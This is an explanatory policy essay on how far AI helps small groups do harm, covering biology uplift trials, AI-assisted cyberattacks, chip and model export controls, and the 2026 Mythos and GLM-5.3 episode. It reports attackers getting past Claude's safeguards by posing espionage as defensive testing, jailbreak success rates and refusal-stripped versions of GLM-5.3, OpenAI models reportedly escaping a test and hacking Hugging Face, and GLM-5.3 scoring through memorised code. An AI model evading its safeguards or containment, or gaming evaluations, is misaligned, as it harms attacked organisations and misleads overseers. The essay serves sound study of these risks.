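Suleyman and Bhaskar recall a seminar at which a professor argued that one person probably already had "the capacity to kill a billion people", and lacked only the motive. If that were true, or if AI made it true, small groups would matter enormously. Researchers have tested a more modest claim by measuring uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with AI than with the tools they already had. They usually compare people who have a model and the internet with people who have only the internet.

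Most of these studies test planning on paper. In 2024 RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. OpenAI ran a similar test that year with 50 biologists and 50 students, and found that GPT-4 raised their accuracy slightly, though the gain could have been due to chance. Later models helped more. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, with only eight to ten people in each group, plans scored an average of 25 percent when written with the internet alone and 63 percent when written with Claude Opus 4. The UK's AISI reported in December 2025 that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related problems as those without.

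Laboratory work is different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone could use the internet. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

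Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) finished the core sequence of three tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the people who had them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and they got further on the tasks they failed to finish. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

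The trial can't rule out a real effect on the core sequence. Its designers expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but far fewer did. As a result, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from about 7 percent to 12. The trial is better evidence that the work is hard for novices, with or without a model. A real attempt would be harder still, since the trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project.

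Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models that outscore experts on biology tests helped so little in the lab. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. Many laboratory skills, such as keeping samples sterile or seeing whether cells look healthy, are also physical and easier to learn by watching. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The people who used the models most did no better than the rest. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them grew more confident that a model would have helped.

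The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Better models should make fewer errors about DNA, but that alone won't teach someone to handle cells. If physical skill is the main obstacle, a small group with one or two trained biologists has more to gain than a group of amateurs, because trained people can spot a bad answer and act on a good one. A state's weapons programme, with its many trained people, also has more to gain than amateurs for the same reason.

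### What AI has contributed to cyberattacks

Hacking needs no laboratory, so an AI model can do much more of the work itself. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped choose which files to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom and drafted the demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. The report also described someone in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and appeared unable to write working malware without AI.

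In February 2026, Amazon reported a larger campaign in which a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited technical skill used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers looked for firewalls with exposed login pages and weak passwords, and found no new flaws. AI let them do this on a scale that would once have taken a larger and more skilled team. When they met well-defended systems, they usually moved on.

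State-linked hackers use the same tools. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers presented the work to Claude as defensive testing for a security firm, and Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of it. People stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. Few of the break-in attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

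In the criminal cases, AI mostly replaced labour and ordinary skill, which a lone operator lacks. A state already has skilled hackers, so AI may help the criminal proportionally more. But the state can run more copies of the model against better-chosen targets, and its staff can correct the model's mistakes.

These cases are probably incomplete evidence. The companies that reported them detected the attacks because the attackers used commercial services or left traces of their work. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no record with the model's developer, and such models have since become much better at hacking. But many of the worst possibilities remain hypothetical. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* presents AI-assisted attacks that cripple a bank or a power company as risks, not as events that have happened.

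### Causing harm and holding power

Carrying out a cyberattack and running a tax system require different abilities, but Suleyman's definition of power as the ability to accomplish goals makes them seem to differ only in degree. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer records, from Mexican government bodies, although some of those bodies denied a breach. Even with those records, the hacker could not have run a tax system, which requires finding out who earns what, collecting money every year, punishing those who refuse and persuading most people to pay without being forced.

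Armed groups can do harm with fairly weak models. An article in War on the Rocks argues that terrorists who attack soft targets can accept imprecise weapons, so less capable open models may be good enough for their drones. Such a group gains from the access effect even if it never catches up with the frontier, but to hold a town, it also needs people to guard it, settle its disputes and keep its water running.

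The non-state groups that have gained most from cheap precision weapons already had some of this. The Houthis governed much of Yemen's population before they began attacking ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles, and Iran helped to arm them. In Hammond's account, a weak Afghan state left an opening for anyone who could supply order, and the Taliban filled it.

Large firms come closer to governing than hackers do. They set rules for billions of users, expel those who break them and charge fees. But they rely on courts to enforce their contracts and on police to protect their buildings. If cheap attacks weakened a state, firms might take over some of its services, as Hammond predicts, without being able to replace its army or courts. A state can lose revenue and public trust for years without any rival taking its place.

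An attack can also strengthen the state it was meant to hurt. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and the US government responded with the Patriot Act and new surveillance programmes. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and notes that much of the new security apparatus remained after the fear that led to it had faded.

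## What should governments do if controls only delay the spread?

The United States has tried to keep its lead in AI mainly by controlling chips. It barred sales of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Scharre advised adding controls on trained models. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that covered both chips and trained models.

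### From the Diffusion Rule to the June 2026 directive

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy American AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy them at all. All other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, though companies that met American security standards could exceed it.

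The rule also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most of the world. It applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below that threshold. It exempted every open-weight model and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Each strong open release would therefore have exempted the closed models it overtook. With open models only months behind, the control on any given model would soon have lapsed.

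On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Officials said the rule would burden American firms and harm relations with dozens of countries in the capped group. Washington has since negotiated chip sales country by country and loosened the rules for China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, but not its newer Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government.

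On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order allowing federal agencies to examine frontier models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with more safeguards and had gone on general release that week. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign users in America and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

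Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every such bypass, so the same standard would halt all new frontier releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

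The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic promised to give federal testers its future frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This testing is still voluntary, but developers now know that the government can take a closed model off the market within hours.

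A government can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In July 2026, Washington and Beijing were both considering limits on open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). US officials threatened sanctions against Chinese developers over distillation, and Beijing was reportedly weighing its own export restrictions. The push for limits also had a commercial motive. A source close to the administration told reporters that leading American laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban every three to five months. Uren expected releases of strong open models to stop soon, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 days later and has since published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

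Uren opposes an outright ban on Chinese open models because American defenders use them too. When some OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, it couldn't use closed American models to analyse the break-in because their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 logged actions in hours. A ban could stop American cloud companies from renting out Chinese models, which would inconvenience many users, but criminals could still keep private copies.

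### The case for keeping AI out of most hands

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues in detail for nonproliferation, policy that tries to keep a capability out of most hands. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rival powers worked to keep those weapons from terrorists because it served their own interests, and the authors think the United States and China have the same interest in keeping advanced AI from them. They worry most about attacks that are much easier to launch than to stop. An engineered virus, for example, could spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, so adding a few capable attackers would matter more than adding many defenders.

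One proposal is for governments to track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and would report resales, inspectors would check that chips were where their owners said, and chips could be designed to stop working outside approved locations. Developers would guard their weights against spies and disloyal employees, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and use filters to catch what the models fail to refuse. They would also check the identity of customers, such as biologists, who need sensitive knowledge for legitimate work.

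Controlling chips remains useful even after a model's weights leak, because chips limit how many copies an attacker can run. The plan's weak point is keeping the weights closed, because it fails if even one developer publishes a dangerous model, and some Chinese companies earn goodwill and customers by publishing their models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject controls on the spread of AI altogether in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they think enforcement would take unprecedented international coordination. They also think controls would leave the technology with a few companies and make society brittle. If safety depends on nobody else having a model, a single leak or open release removes the protection, and by then people may have neglected every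 other defence.

If controls only delay the spread, governments could aim for resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from attacks no matter who has the technology. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the customer is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, browsers and trained staff have more context and can stop the message later.

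Uren reports a Romanian case that shows how much these ordinary defences matter. In July 2026 a hacker logged into the national land registry with valid credentials, failed to extort money from it, and wiped the whole database and its backups. Property sales stopped across the country. A backup out of the hacker's reach would have helped. Uren's account mentions no AI, and keeping a frontier model secret would have made no difference.

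Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on how long defenders need to prepare. Hospitals and water utilities often run equipment that is hard to update and takes years to replace. Biological defenses can't be updated overnight either, though trials so far have found that AI gives novices little benefit in the laboratory. Temporary controls may still be worth having if they last through the months when defenders are most exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restrictions keep the same tools from many defenders, so the delay helps only if the defenders who need the tools have access during it.

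### Open models and defensive technology

Supporters of open models care about who controls AI as well as who might misuse it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that export controls and restricted releases could consolidate power in a few companies and US agencies without repairing the weaknesses that make cyberattacks so damaging.

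Open models weaken the companies that sell closed ones, but the supply of open models also depends on a few wealthy companies. The harder problem is that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, even if it turns out to be much more dangerous than expected. A company that keeps its model closed can cut off anyone it finds misusing it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tries to avoid choosing between openness and control. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposes "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration. Societies would speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as software provably free of certain flaws, better indoor air filters, and early detection of new viruses. Buterin compares this to Switzerland's mountains, which helped its communities govern themselves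 by making the country easier to defend.

Many defensive tools can also be used to attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's maker fix them or help a thief exploit them. Defences also have to reach the people they protect, and markets may not pay for that. Buterin concedes that defences may not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested holding in reserve a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. That would require controls on chips much like those Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want.

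### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

A case in 2026 tested these arguments. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from sale. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and Glasswing's members later found more than 10,000 in critical software.

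After a flaw is found, someone must still confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes this work in unusual detail. One release of the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that ordinary actions such as visiting a web page could trigger them. At least one was 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

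Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over a computer. The 271 bugs were therefore not 271 separate ways to do so. Mozilla also saw the model try repeatedly to break out by a route that engineers had closed earlier by changing the browser's design. This is good evidence for resilience, because the change blocked attacks without anyone having to find each bug first.

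In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had built on the same base as GLM-5.2. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to later training and calls the model's cyber skill "emergent". The skill was at least partly intended, though, because Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

The company withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model at 320 billion parameters, so at one byte each it fits on a single eight-chip server. That server costs about $16 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed.

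Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai defended the release by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced security tools. The company offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers run. It admitted that it couldn't control what people did with the weights.

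Three organisations then assessed the model. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published a direct comparison with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). On a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded.

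Anthropic's testers also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the method. The trials measured how often the model complied, not whether the resulting attack would have worked. Within days of the release, outside developers had published versions that rarely refuse requests. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result, but the other two assessments also found a large advance for an open model.

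In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar test. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which came out about eight months before GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a separate bug-finding test, GLM-5.3 drew on memorised code in roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Its score on that test may therefore overstate its ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software.

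Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Blanco reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, building an attack on a publicly known flaw cost $20.40. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but many organisations install fixes by hand. In July the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days, probably because people were using AI to look for them. Administrators had to deal with them all at once, so the defenders' success in finding flaws left organisations that were slow to install fixes more exposed for a while.

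### Has anyone used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack?

By 6 October the weights had been public for more than a month, and nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who often defends open models, based an objection on this in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. By Blanco's account, Lambert argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos itself, the world would probably have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden break. Public evidence also linked most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Lambert admitted he had much to learn about the security industry and expected it would take years to find out the true answer.

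Within weeks, Lambert was questioning this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). A rush of critical flaws in October, including one in the software platform GitLab, led people to call the month "Black October". Lambert also mentions a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but cautions that such exchanges have a long history of hacks. Security teams were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working.

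No real attack seems to have been traced to GLM-5.3, at least until the end of October. AsiaOne's article of 29 October cites several laboratory tests of the model but no real attack. The flaws disclosed that month show that software was vulnerable, but they don't show that criminals had used the model against it. Still, this is weak evidence of safety, because attacks with privately run models are hard to trace. Even before Z.ai released the model's weights, researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios.

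### What the head start was worth

Supporters of nonproliferation can fairly say that withholding Mythos Preview helped. In April, Mozilla fixed more security bugs than it would have in a year at its 2025 pace, months before attackers could download a comparable model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 7 April, attackers would have had the same tool that day. But withholding the model was a company's decision about its own product. Export controls didn't prevent GLM-5.3, and it's hard to know whether Z.ai would have finished it sooner with more chips.

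Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that the capability spread anyway, in less time than many organisations take to replace a server, and that repairs and good design were what protected Firefox's users. It is harder for them to account for the fact that many of those repairs depended on a restricted release. Glasswing used nonproliferation to build resilience, so it is difficult to credit one without the other.

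The open-source side can cite Hugging Face's investigation and the flaws that Z.ai's models found. It can also reasonably complain that Anthropic chose who got protected first. But defenders don't always need open weights. Before Mozilla received Mythos Preview, it had found serious bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that anyone could pay to use. Wide access to closed models with some monitoring would meet part of the demand, but not from defenders whose work the safeguards block or who can't send their data to an outside provider. Firefox's earlier redesign gives some support to Buterin's approach, because it worked regardless of which model the attacker had.

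A head start also helps much less when organisations can't use it. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) argues that AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but only government can build a long-term defence. For a hospital with old equipment, that might mean money for replacements, backups that survive an intrusion, and staff to install fixes. Idaho National Laboratory describes the contest between software attackers and defenders as a treadmill that AI has sped up, but a mechanical limit on a pump can prevent damage whatever happens to its control software.

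Governments can't yet count on another head start like the one in April. No American rule required Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back. The White House's review is voluntary and lasts a month at most, while Glasswing's members had more than four months.
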